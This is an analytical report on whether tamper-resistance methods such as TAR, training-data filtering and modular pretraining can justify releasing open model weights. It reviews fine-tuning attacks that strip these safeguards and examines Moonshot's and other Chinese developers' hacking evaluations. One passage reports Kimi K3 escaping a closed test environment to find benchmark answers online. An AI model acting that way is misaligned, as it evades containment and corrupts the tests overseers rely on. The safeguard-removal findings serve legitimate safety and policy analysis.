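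### Looking for a documented case

The public record contains no clear case in which a tamper-resistance result led a developer to publish a model it would otherwise have withheld. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) comes closest to an official statement that tamper-resistance claims widen release. It reports that developers have sometimes pointed to data filtering as "a justification for openly releasing model weights", but it does not claim that filtering changed any particular decision.

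Biological models are the most promising place to look for evidence of this. Maiwald and colleagues name two open models whose developers filtered the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. The filtering may well have made these developers more willing to publish. However, Maiwald and colleagues say that nobody had tested the tamper resistance of filtering in such models before their own work in 2026. If so, the developers may have expected the filtering to last, but they had no published measurement of how long it would.

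Among language models, gpt-oss is weak evidence for this view. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the model's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. But Wallace and colleagues found that its biological ability was similar to that of o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in this way, so the filtering had little visible effect. OpenAI based its case for release on capability tests.

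Thinking Machines also relied mainly on capability when it published Inkling. It ran a worst-case fine-tuning study, had four outside organisations test the model, and concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Meta did extra safety training before it published Muse Spark Open, as one would expect from the licensing effect, but it never claimed that the training would survive tampering.

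Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data before publishing it. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Even with this safeguard, the model was much better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the launch announcement already promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot had also published the previous model, so it would quite possibly have published this one without the change.

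### Why the missing record is weak evidence

A developer has little reason to document that a tamper-resistance claim led it to publish a model's weights. It would have to admit that the model was too dangerous to publish without the safeguard, which would invite criticism if the safeguard later failed. Companies also rarely announce that they have decided to withhold a model, so outsiders seldom learn when a new result has reversed such a decision.

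Developers have also published few relevant tests. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field in March 2026, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They add that developers often don't document how much data they filtered.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none occurred. As a rough calculation, if five licensing decisions had taken place and each had a one-in-ten chance of leaving a clear public record, the chance of finding no record would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The lack of a case would be much stronger evidence if developers routinely published their thresholds, failed versions and reasons for release.

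There is some reason to doubt that tamper-resistance claims have often widened release so far. Existing safeguards may have been too weak to persuade a cautious developer, and most open models may have seemed safe enough to publish without them. Both conditions could change as open models become more dangerous and safeguards improve.

DeepSeek's policy may make future cases easier to find. According to 程, the company will publish a model card with every general-purpose release, including a summary of the test results and the reasons for the decision. If DeepSeek held back an L2 model, removed a dangerous ability, showed that retraining did not restore it and then published the weights, the card could document the whole sequence. At L3 the crucial evidence might stay private, because the policy requires only an internal record of the safety margin.

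## Whether tamper-resistance results can support a release decision

Whether a tamper-resistance result should change a developer's release decision depends on how well the safeguard resists removal once other people have the weights. If they can remove it with little effort, a release that relies on it is unjustified, and a developer who follows the research has little reason to change a decision because of the result.

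Researchers have mostly tried to protect open-weight models either by training a finished model to resist later retraining or by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The evidence for filtering is much stronger, but nearly all of it concerns biology and small models.

### Training a finished model to resist retraining

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They applied it to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress the model's expert knowledge of biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking.

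The researchers first scrambled the model's internal response to text on the protected subject, so that it could no longer answer questions about it. Retraining would have undone this change, so they then simulated an attacker retraining the model for 64 steps. They adjusted the pre-attack weights so that the same attack would recover less of the lost knowledge. They repeated this 750 times, while also training the model on ordinary material to limit the damage to its other abilities.

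The researchers measured the result with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for weapons knowledge without containing the most hazardous facts. Guessing gives a score of 25%. They ran up to 26 different attacks on each protected model, usually for 500 steps each.

| Protected subject | Score of the unprotected model | Average score of the TAR model after attacks | General knowledge before and after TAR |
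|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The protection looked strong, but it lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which few companies would accept in a model meant for use. A version of TAR meant to preserve refusals gave weaker protection. After retraining, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues also acknowledged that TAR was weaker against some attacks unlike those used in its training.

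### When outsiders repeated the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues, a group at Princeton and Google, soon found that these results depended heavily on details of the testing (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They examined a version of the TAR paper that claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps (another version claims hundreds). They repeated three of the TAR developers' own attacks on the biology model the developers had published. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%.

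Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, varying only the randomness in training. The best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. The developers had reported their results accurately, since their figures fell within the range of the repeated runs, but an attacker whose first attempt fails can try again.

An early version of the protected model scored above 45% without any retraining when the researchers presented the test questions in a different format. A later version fixed this but handled harmless biology questions badly. Retraining on material unrelated to weapons also brought back most of the suppressed knowledge, which suggests that TAR had hidden it rather than removed it. RepNoise, a second method the researchers examined, failed in similar ways.

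The way developers summarise their tests can hide successful attacks. Of the 28 attacks on the biology model in the version that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 were variations of one approach on one dataset, and the main result was an average over all 28. A safeguard that stops 27 of 28 attacks has an excellent average but gives little protection against someone who finds the remaining one.

Newer defences have also failed to withstand tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences such as TAR. It used nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials for each attack on each model. It scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test. Every model had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. The benchmark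 measured refusals, so its results are not evidence against data filtering.

In November 2025, Casper, the MIT researcher who counted about 7,000 shared models with their safeguards removed, estimated that tamper-resistance methods applied after the main training withstand "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" steps of further training. The TamperBench results give no reason to revise his estimate much. A developer that knows this literature should give almost no weight to a claim that its model will keep refusing harmful requests once the weights are published.

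### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Casper's estimate for data filtering was about ten times better. It comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study he co-led in which researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens (word fragments).

The researchers had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents related to dangerous biology. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. In the strictest version, they discarded all flagged documents, which made up about 8% of documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a small classifier read the documents flagged for the final phase and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

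The researchers attacked the filtered models by retraining them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted throughout, and the researchers measured no loss in unrelated abilities. Retraining on harmless text had brought the knowledge back in models protected with TAR, but it did not do so in the filtered models, presumably because they had never learned it.

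Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using dangerous text that someone gives it, so O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit-breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts how a model processes such text. The combination worked until they also retrained the model, and none of their defences withstood both retraining and being given dangerous text. They also tried teaching the models false biology, but this often raised their scores on the questions it was meant to make harder.

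The test was also narrow. The models were much less capable than leading models of the same size, and the researchers hadn't trained them to follow instructions. Multiple-choice questions about biology are a poor measure of whether a model could help plan an attack, and the original WMDP questions are easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues built harder versions.

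They also asked whether 10,000 steps is enough, and conceded that it is not many in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the attack cost around $200. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more for little extra money.

O'Brien and colleagues put more hope in the difficulty of finding the right data. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute. The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how much good data an attacker would need. The argument does not apply to protein models like those Maiwald and colleagues studied, because databases of viral proteins are public.

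### What happened when OpenAI cut its biology data

In the best-documented attempt by a large company to limit biology training data, OpenAI reused a filter from GPT-4o and halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss. Disappointingly, gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which Wallace and colleagues had expected to do better. They had trained both models to stop refusing, so refusals did not distort the comparison.

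Casper and colleagues treat this as a case of ineffective filtering. But the comparison mainly tests the effect of halving the datasets, and a model can learn a fact from half as many documents. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document, so the two results are compatible. Wallace and colleagues also suggested, more hopefully, that if halving the data made little difference, an attacker may gain little by adding biology data back.

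The result still matters for release decisions, because a company can truthfully announce that it filtered its data even when the filtering had no visible effect on what the model can do. Outsiders usually can't tell when this has happened. A researcher quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) said of the large AI companies' filtering, "who knows if they do it". She attributed their secrecy to competition and copyright concerns. OpenAI at least published the comparison, even though the result was unfavorable to its own safeguard.

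### Newer methods

Filtering whole documents out of training data discards harmless text and still lets some dangerous text through. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens and found that this suppressed models' ability in the unwanted subject with less damage to their other abilities. The method became more effective as models grew. They warned that the trend could reverse in very large models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that a filter misses or from a few examples in a prompt.

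Filtering also requires a company to train two models if it wants to offer virology to approved laboratories and withhold it from everyone else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method AE Studio developed with Anthropic to avoid training a second model. GRAM adds a small removable module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. Training on virology papers always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module, which the developer can delete after training.

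The researchers tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, used as a stand-in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out from the start and had little effect on other abilities, and GRAM needed one training run instead of five. The four modules can be switched on or off separately, which gives 16 possible configurations. GRAM also worked better than filtering when the data was poorly labelled. When the researchers labelled only half the training data, the filtered model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. With GRAM the figure was 60%, so the model still retained substantial knowledge of those subjects.

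GRAM could make publication more attractive because a company could sell access to its complete model and publish the same model without the sensitive modules, without much extra cost. Dario Amodei cited GRAM in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights as one of several "promising methods" for making open-weight models safer.

Tamper-resistance results can't yet support a release decision. Roland and colleagues attacked their models with only about half a million tokens and expected a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. Resistance grew with model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but they used the same amount of attack data at every size, so it was a smaller share of the larger models' training data. They also measured how well the models predicted text, not what the models could do. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*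 calls the results preliminary, and the company has not used GRAM in any production model.

In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi published *DETER*, which adds active suppression to filtering. They removed medical documents from the training data, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, which make a model better at predicting its training text, they took one step that made it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took for each model to match an unfiltered one.

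For their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, that took 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. The advantage grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest, and general performance barely suffered. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model had trained on. When measured on medical questions instead of medical papers, the advantage over token-level filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

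These results are also hard to compare with those of other studies. Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens in this experiment, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 305 million. The studies used different subjects, filters and model sizes. Glarou and Jaggi also measured how well models predicted text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how well they answered questions. A developer could choose whichever measure made its safeguard look durable.

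### What a result would have to show

A developer that wants to justify publishing model weights because it has a safeguard has to specify which attackers the safeguard will stop. Researchers have made very different assumptions about the attackers.

| Study | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues | Usually 500 steps of retraining |
| Roland and colleagues | Retraining on about 0.5 million tokens |
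| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, at a cost of perhaps $200 |
| Wallace and colleagues | Expert retraining with specialised data and a seven-figure computing budget |

OpenAI's study measured a model's abilities, not the durability of a safeguard, but its attacker is the most realistic one for a frontier model. Nobody has shown that a safeguard can withstand that attacker. If the cost of an attack rises in proportion to a model's size and the number of steps stays the same, the $200 attack would cost about $20,000 on a model a hundred times larger. Even if the attacker also spent $200,000 on data, the total would be about $220,000. However, the number of steps might rise or fall with size, and research on scaling has covered only models far smaller than those companies now publish.

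The developer also has to consider who else might undo the safeguard, because an amateur can download a copy that someone else has altered. Users have already shared thousands of models with the safeguards removed. Fewer people would want to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, but a virology laboratory might do so for its own research and share the weights. The relevant budget is therefore that of the best-equipped person willing to publish an altered copy, which could be far larger than a typical attacker's.

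Qi and colleagues suggest a more modest claim, modelled on the ratings of safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't imply that nobody can open the safe, and a buyer can judge whether 15 minutes is enough. An equivalent claim for a model would state the kinds of modification testers tried, the computing power and data they had, and the worst result over repeated runs. It would also have to cover a model that has been retrained and given search tools and dangerous documents, because that combination defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*.

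Independent testers are essential because developers can miss failures even when they test thoroughly. TAR's developers tested it unusually hard, adding new attacks whenever one broke an early version, but outsiders still found failures they had missed by running the same attacks again. Those outsiders worked on weights that were already public. This did no harm with a small research model, but with a dangerous one the discovery would come too late to prevent the release. Testers would need the release candidate's weights before publication, enough time and money to try their own attacks, and permission to publish what they found. The developer should also commit in advance to what result would stop the release, which OpenAI did not do publicly for gpt-oss.

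Few developers have come near this standard. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing what their models could do without safeguards. OpenAI and Thinking Machines have since run worst-case fine-tuning studies, but both used the results to argue that their models were not very dangerous, and neither argued that a safeguard would last.

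At present, a developer with a well-tested filter could justify the narrow claim that the model gives less help with biological weapons to someone who has little money, no specialised data and no way to download a copy with the filtered knowledge restored. This claim could reasonably be the deciding reason to publish a model only slightly more dangerous than those already available. It would not justify publishing a model that could seriously help a well-funded group.

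### Why success in biology may not carry over to hacking

Filtering training data seems to work best on precise knowledge that appears in only a small part of the data. O'Brien and colleagues suggested this as the reason filtering kept dangerous biology out of their models, when other researchers had failed to filter out toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model can learn a general tendency from almost any text, but it is unlikely to guess the details of a laboratory method it has never read about.

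Much of hacking is closer to a general skill. Attacking a program and fixing its bugs both require reading code, working out how it can fail and trying things until one works. Removing everything that teaches this would ruin the model as a coding assistant, which is a major reason people download it. It would also hurt defenders who need to analyse attack code, as the staff at Hugging Face did. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive skills as an open problem, and Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to cleanly separate two abilities that overlap heavily.

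Some of the studies above report success in cybersecurity, but they measured something narrower than hacking ability. TAR suppressed answers to multiple-choice questions. GRAM removed what a model had learned from security research papers, while the shared weights kept learning from a large collection of ordinary code. A model could lose all that knowledge from papers and still be good at finding flaws in software.

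In the gpt-oss tests, the fine-tuned model failed at hacking mostly through general faults such as poor time management. Developers are working to fix these faults to make their models better at ordinary work. As they succeed, hacking ability is likely to rise even if the training data contain nothing about attacks. Consistent with this, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored 81% on a hacking test after the company removed material about attacks from its training data.

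Scarce data also offers less protection against hacking than against biological misuse. OpenAI trained its hacking version of gpt-oss partly on challenges from public competitions, whereas dangerous biological data takes experts and money to assemble. A developer with an excellent biology filter would still need a separate argument for publishing a model that is good at hacking. For now, that argument would have to rest on the model's measured abilities or on what attackers can already download, because no published safeguard has been shown to remove hacking skill and prevent attackers from restoring it.

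## What Chinese developers have done under competition

Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all published the weights of strong models in 2026. If safety evidence changed what even these close rivals did, the claim that they publish regardless of it is too strong. Hacking skill is hard to filter out of a model, and outside evaluators have measured it more closely than any other skill in Chinese open-weight models.

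Moonshot offers the best test, because it published two flagship models about three months apart and handled them differently.

### Kimi K3 and the test before its release

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, K3 overtook Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was only a month old. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), listed many benchmark results but no safety tests. The closest it came to a safety warning was a note that K3 might "make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf". Constantin reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August, when it escaped from a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

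AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking ability while only the hosted version was available. They published the results on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

The first test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The second test is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

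| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The 76.2% average comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking, scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack on average. K3 was therefore far behind the best closed models but clearly ahead of the previous best open one.

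The single complete attack showed that K3 could break into a small, weakly defended company network without human help, once given initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack would be harder. The evaluators called their results preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability was based only on ExploitBench.

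They also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks. The gap with the American models is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because AISI and CAISI switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while the public versions have them on. In one of Moonshot's own coding benchmarks, 10% of the tasks triggered the cyber filter on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some attackers might have got more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refused them.

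### Whether the result changed anything

Moonshot published the weights on Monday 27 July, as promised. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, points out that the one visible change was to the licence. The Kimi K2 licence had added a single condition, that very large commercial users display the model's name. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls the K3 licence restrictive. The change looks commercial, because licence terms matter to companies that want to sell access to the model but do nothing to stop a criminal who has downloaded it.

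Moonshot released Kimi K3's technical report at the same time as the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Outsiders therefore had no chance to examine any tests in the report before the weights were public and could no longer be recalled.

Moonshot set the release date for K3's weights a week before the government assessment appeared, and in its launch post it named no result that would have delayed them. A company that took the assessment seriously could still have released the weights, because K3 was well behind closed models. The result was bad only in comparison with other open-weight models, since K3 was better at hacking than any model people could already download. Nothing suggests that safety evidence mattered to this decision, but the release doesn't show what Moonshot would have done if K3 had matched the best American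 models.

K3's modest hacking score is also poor evidence that Moonshot took precautions. The Decoder suggests that the model's weakness in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. If he is right, Anthropic's filters may have done more than Moonshot did to keep hacking examples out of K3's training.

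An outside company, Irregular, later ran K3 on its own machines. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had seen complete a task in CyScenarioBench, a set of long, multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that benchmark. K3 completed no tasks in a harder set that requires finding new flaws in real software. Irregular's results fit the government assessment, and both show K3 ahead of GLM-5.2.

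Earlier Chinese models had raised fewer such concerns. Moonshot's 2025 model Kimi K2 Thinking was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's gpt-oss, which attackers could already download. In CAISI's evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on one hacking test and 40.0% on another, while gpt-oss scored 42.2% and 49.5%. By July 2026, Moonshot was improving on the hacking ability of the best open-weight models, so its own precautions mattered more.

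### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on 23 October, under more pressure than before. *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) notes that newer models from Z.ai and DeepSeek had gained on K3 in the rankings. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training. In most of the additional training, the model attempted tasks in hundreds of subjects and received rewards for success, a method called reinforcement learning.

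Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training went on. Maier says the company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", in a statement quoted by AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It also argued that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review, and that hacking ability should spread gradually.

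Moonshot then measured the effect on a private test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code with its usual protections switched on. Moonshot also tested DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash and a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the removal.

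| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test had 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The last column is inferred from the scores. All four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21, which would be unlikely if the test had an unrelated number of tasks. The test could also have a multiple of 21 tasks, such as 42.

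If there were 21 tasks, K3.1 Pro completed two fewer after the removal, and the released model completed one fewer than DeepSeek's. Two runs of the same model could easily differ by that much. The removal may well have reduced the model's hacking ability, as Moonshot concluded, but the evidence for it is weak. The improvement over K3, from 7 tasks to 17, is much too large to be due to chance.

At face value, the scores imply that the new training would have raised K3's score by about 57 percentage points, and that the removal reduced this gain by 9.5 points, or a sixth. This is roughly what one would expect if hacking depends mostly on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept.

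### What the removal says about Moonshot's decision

Safety evidence changed the form of Moonshot's release. The company noticed a dangerous trend during training, changed the training and measured the result. This is better evidence that safety influenced the release than a reassuring test published with the weights. Moonshot also did this work before it announced a release date, whereas the government assessment of K3 came afterwards.

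There is no sign that the filtering affected whether Moonshot published. It may have made Moonshot willing to publish, since the company might have withheld the unfiltered version, but nothing Moonshot has made public suggests that it considered doing so.

The removal also seems to have put Moonshot at little disadvantage. The company reported gains in every subject it trained on. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test of command-line work, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. In the decision rule, the safeguard barely reduced *V*, so even a developer that gave little weight to harm could justify it. A removal that made K3.1 Pro noticeably worse at coding would have been much stronger evidence of Moonshot's priorities.

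Moonshot did not report whether fine-tuning would restore the lost skill, but it probably would. Moonshot removed the material only from the training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro, so the new model kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. The missing practice is also easy to replace, because public databases describe thousands of software flaws and a program can check whether an attack worked. The model's size would stop most individuals from retraining it, but not a well-equipped group. Such a group might not need to retrain it, because the published model already solves four fifths of the tasks.

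### Two meanings of "absolute frontier"

The "absolute frontier" in Moonshot's stated aim could mean the highest hacking ability of any open-weight model, or of any model at all.

If it means open-weight models, the aim was met only because of the removal. The unfiltered version scored 90.5%, above DeepSeek's 85.7%, and the released version scored below DeepSeek's. If V4.1-Flash were the reference model, DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 would put the unfiltered version under the stricter L2 rules and the filtered version under L1.

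That result depends on a difference of perhaps one task in a test that Moonshot designed and ran. Moonshot also had an incentive to find a high score for DeepSeek, because a strong open rival makes Moonshot's own release look less risky. This is no reason to think that Moonshot exaggerated, but an outsider would want to repeat the comparison.

If "absolute frontier" means all models, the unfiltered version would probably have met the stated aim too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already far better at hacking, and solving two more tasks on this test would not have closed the gap. The removal may still have given Moonshot some extra margin.

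The broader meaning fits Moonshot's words and behaviour better. The word "absolute" suggests it, and Maier notes that the company justified the release by saying K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. K3, released in July, was better at hacking than the previous best open-weight model but worse than the closed ones, so it would have met only the broad version of the aim. However, Moonshot may not have adopted the aim until after K3.

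Read broadly, the aim constrains Moonshot very little. It would stop a release only if Moonshot's model were better at hacking than the best closed models. As long as Moonshot trails those models, it can publish everything it makes, however dangerous, and the limit rises whenever OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger model.

### AISI's test of the published model

AISI published an outside test of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability on 8 December, more than a month after the weights were released. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares K3.1 Pro with a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, which AISI built with stronger defences than the network it had used for K3.

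*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from attacks on two networks. The first was a small company's network with antivirus software running on every machine, and the models started inside it. K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2. On the second network, the models started from outside, with no passwords and only a vulnerable website to attack. K3.1 Pro succeeded once in 10 attempts, for about $42 in fees, while Mythos 5 got no further than step 21.

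The third network had no known weaknesses, and neither model broke into it in 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. With so few attempts, AISI could not rule out modest differences between K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5. As in the July test, no human defenders were watching.

AISI describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach this level on the new networks. By that measure, Moonshot extended what open-weight models can do, despite removing security material. The finding is consistent with Moonshot's private test, which measured how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. AISI did not test that skill separately. A model can be slightly worse than a rival at exploiting single flaws and still be better at conducting a whole attack, which also takes planning, persistence and the ability to recover from mistakes. Moonshot had trained K3.1 Pro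 heavily on long tasks of this kind, and removing security material would probably not affect its performance on them much.

Astra's success on the third network supports the broader reading of Moonshot's claim, since K3.1 Pro was well behind the best closed model. Open-weight models remained four to seven months behind closed ones, as AISI had estimated in July, but the skills they were gaining had become more serious. AISI expects that during 2027, open-weight models will match the best closed models of December 2026.

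K3.1 Pro also refused none of the tasks, and AISI didn't need to trick or modify it. Moonshot's preference for removing data over adding refusals makes sense for downloaded weights, because attackers can strip refusals out. It makes less sense for the hosted version, which AISI used. Few people own the hardware to run a model this large, so many attackers would have to rent access, and Moonshot could refuse their requests or ban them on its own service. Other companies can host the weights without such checks, but an attacker would still have to find one that does.

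AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 before Moonshot released the weights, so the company could have acted on the findings. But AISI's report on K3.1 Pro came too late to change the release.

### Other reasons for the removal

Moonshot had several reasons besides its test results to look responsible in October 2026. In July the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, according to Constantin, and the Trump administration had considered a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Removing hacking material gives Moonshot something to tell American officials who call Chinese models dangerous and customers who worry about a ban, though it doesn't address the accusations about chips and distillation.

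Investors may also have mattered. *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* links to a report on the company's planned stock market listing, and a company preparing to sell shares has reason to avoid a hacking scandal. K3's escape from its test environment had also embarrassed the company only two months earlier.

Pressure from Beijing is a weaker explanation for this model. About a week before the launch, the Chinese government proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious code, along with limits on AI tools for finding software flaws (*China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports*, Deccan Chronicle, 16 October 2026). Moonshot must have removed the training material well before that, since it still had to train and test the model. It could have acted on an informal warning, but there is no public evidence of one.

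Some details are hard to explain as public relations. Moonshot published a score of 81% for a model it was about to give away, and showed that its precaution had made only a small difference. A company interested only in appearances could have announced the removal without the numbers. Maier calls the cyber section frank and unusual for a launch post, and suggests that other developers could be asked for the same comparison.

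Moonshot may have had more than one of these motives. Why it weakened the model doesn't change how much harm an attacker can do with the published version, but it helps predict what Moonshot will do next. A company that acts on its own findings should take stronger measures as its models become more dangerous, while one that acts to satisfy Washington or investors may do only enough to satisfy them.

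### Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba

Z.ai gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights to the public. Such early access is especially useful against hacking, because defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have it.

The published model was still good at hacking. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes their account and judges that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that caused alarm about hacking in April. Whatever Z.ai's safety evaluations found before the release, the company did not withhold the model.

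Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued in the autumn that the release of GLM-5.3 did little visible harm and that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been "fine". At the end of October, after a wave of serious software flaws that people called "Black October", he still largely held this view but was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, a criminal would still have to set up the website and attract visitors. The number of reported flaws is also a poor measure of harm from open models, because defenders use AI to find flaws too.

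DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash before adopting its December policy on releasing weights, so the policy could not have affected that release. DeepSeek may have tested the model under earlier procedures. The 85.7% score suggests that V4.1-Flash was about as good as K3.1 Pro at exploiting known flaws, but the score comes from a competitor's private test. DeepSeek's next flagship will be a better test of the policy, especially if it beats every open-weight rival at hacking and the policy's stricter requirements apply.

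Alibaba and Moonshot each removed material on attacks from a flagship model's training data, and they announced this less than four weeks apart. Moonshot then published its weights, while Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, probably to protect its cloud business. Because the two companies made opposite choices after taking a similar precaution, the precaution alone can't explain either choice. If Alibaba also removes this material from the training data of the smaller Qwen4 models it plans to publish, the precaution will apply to downloaded models, whose use a hosted filter can't screen.

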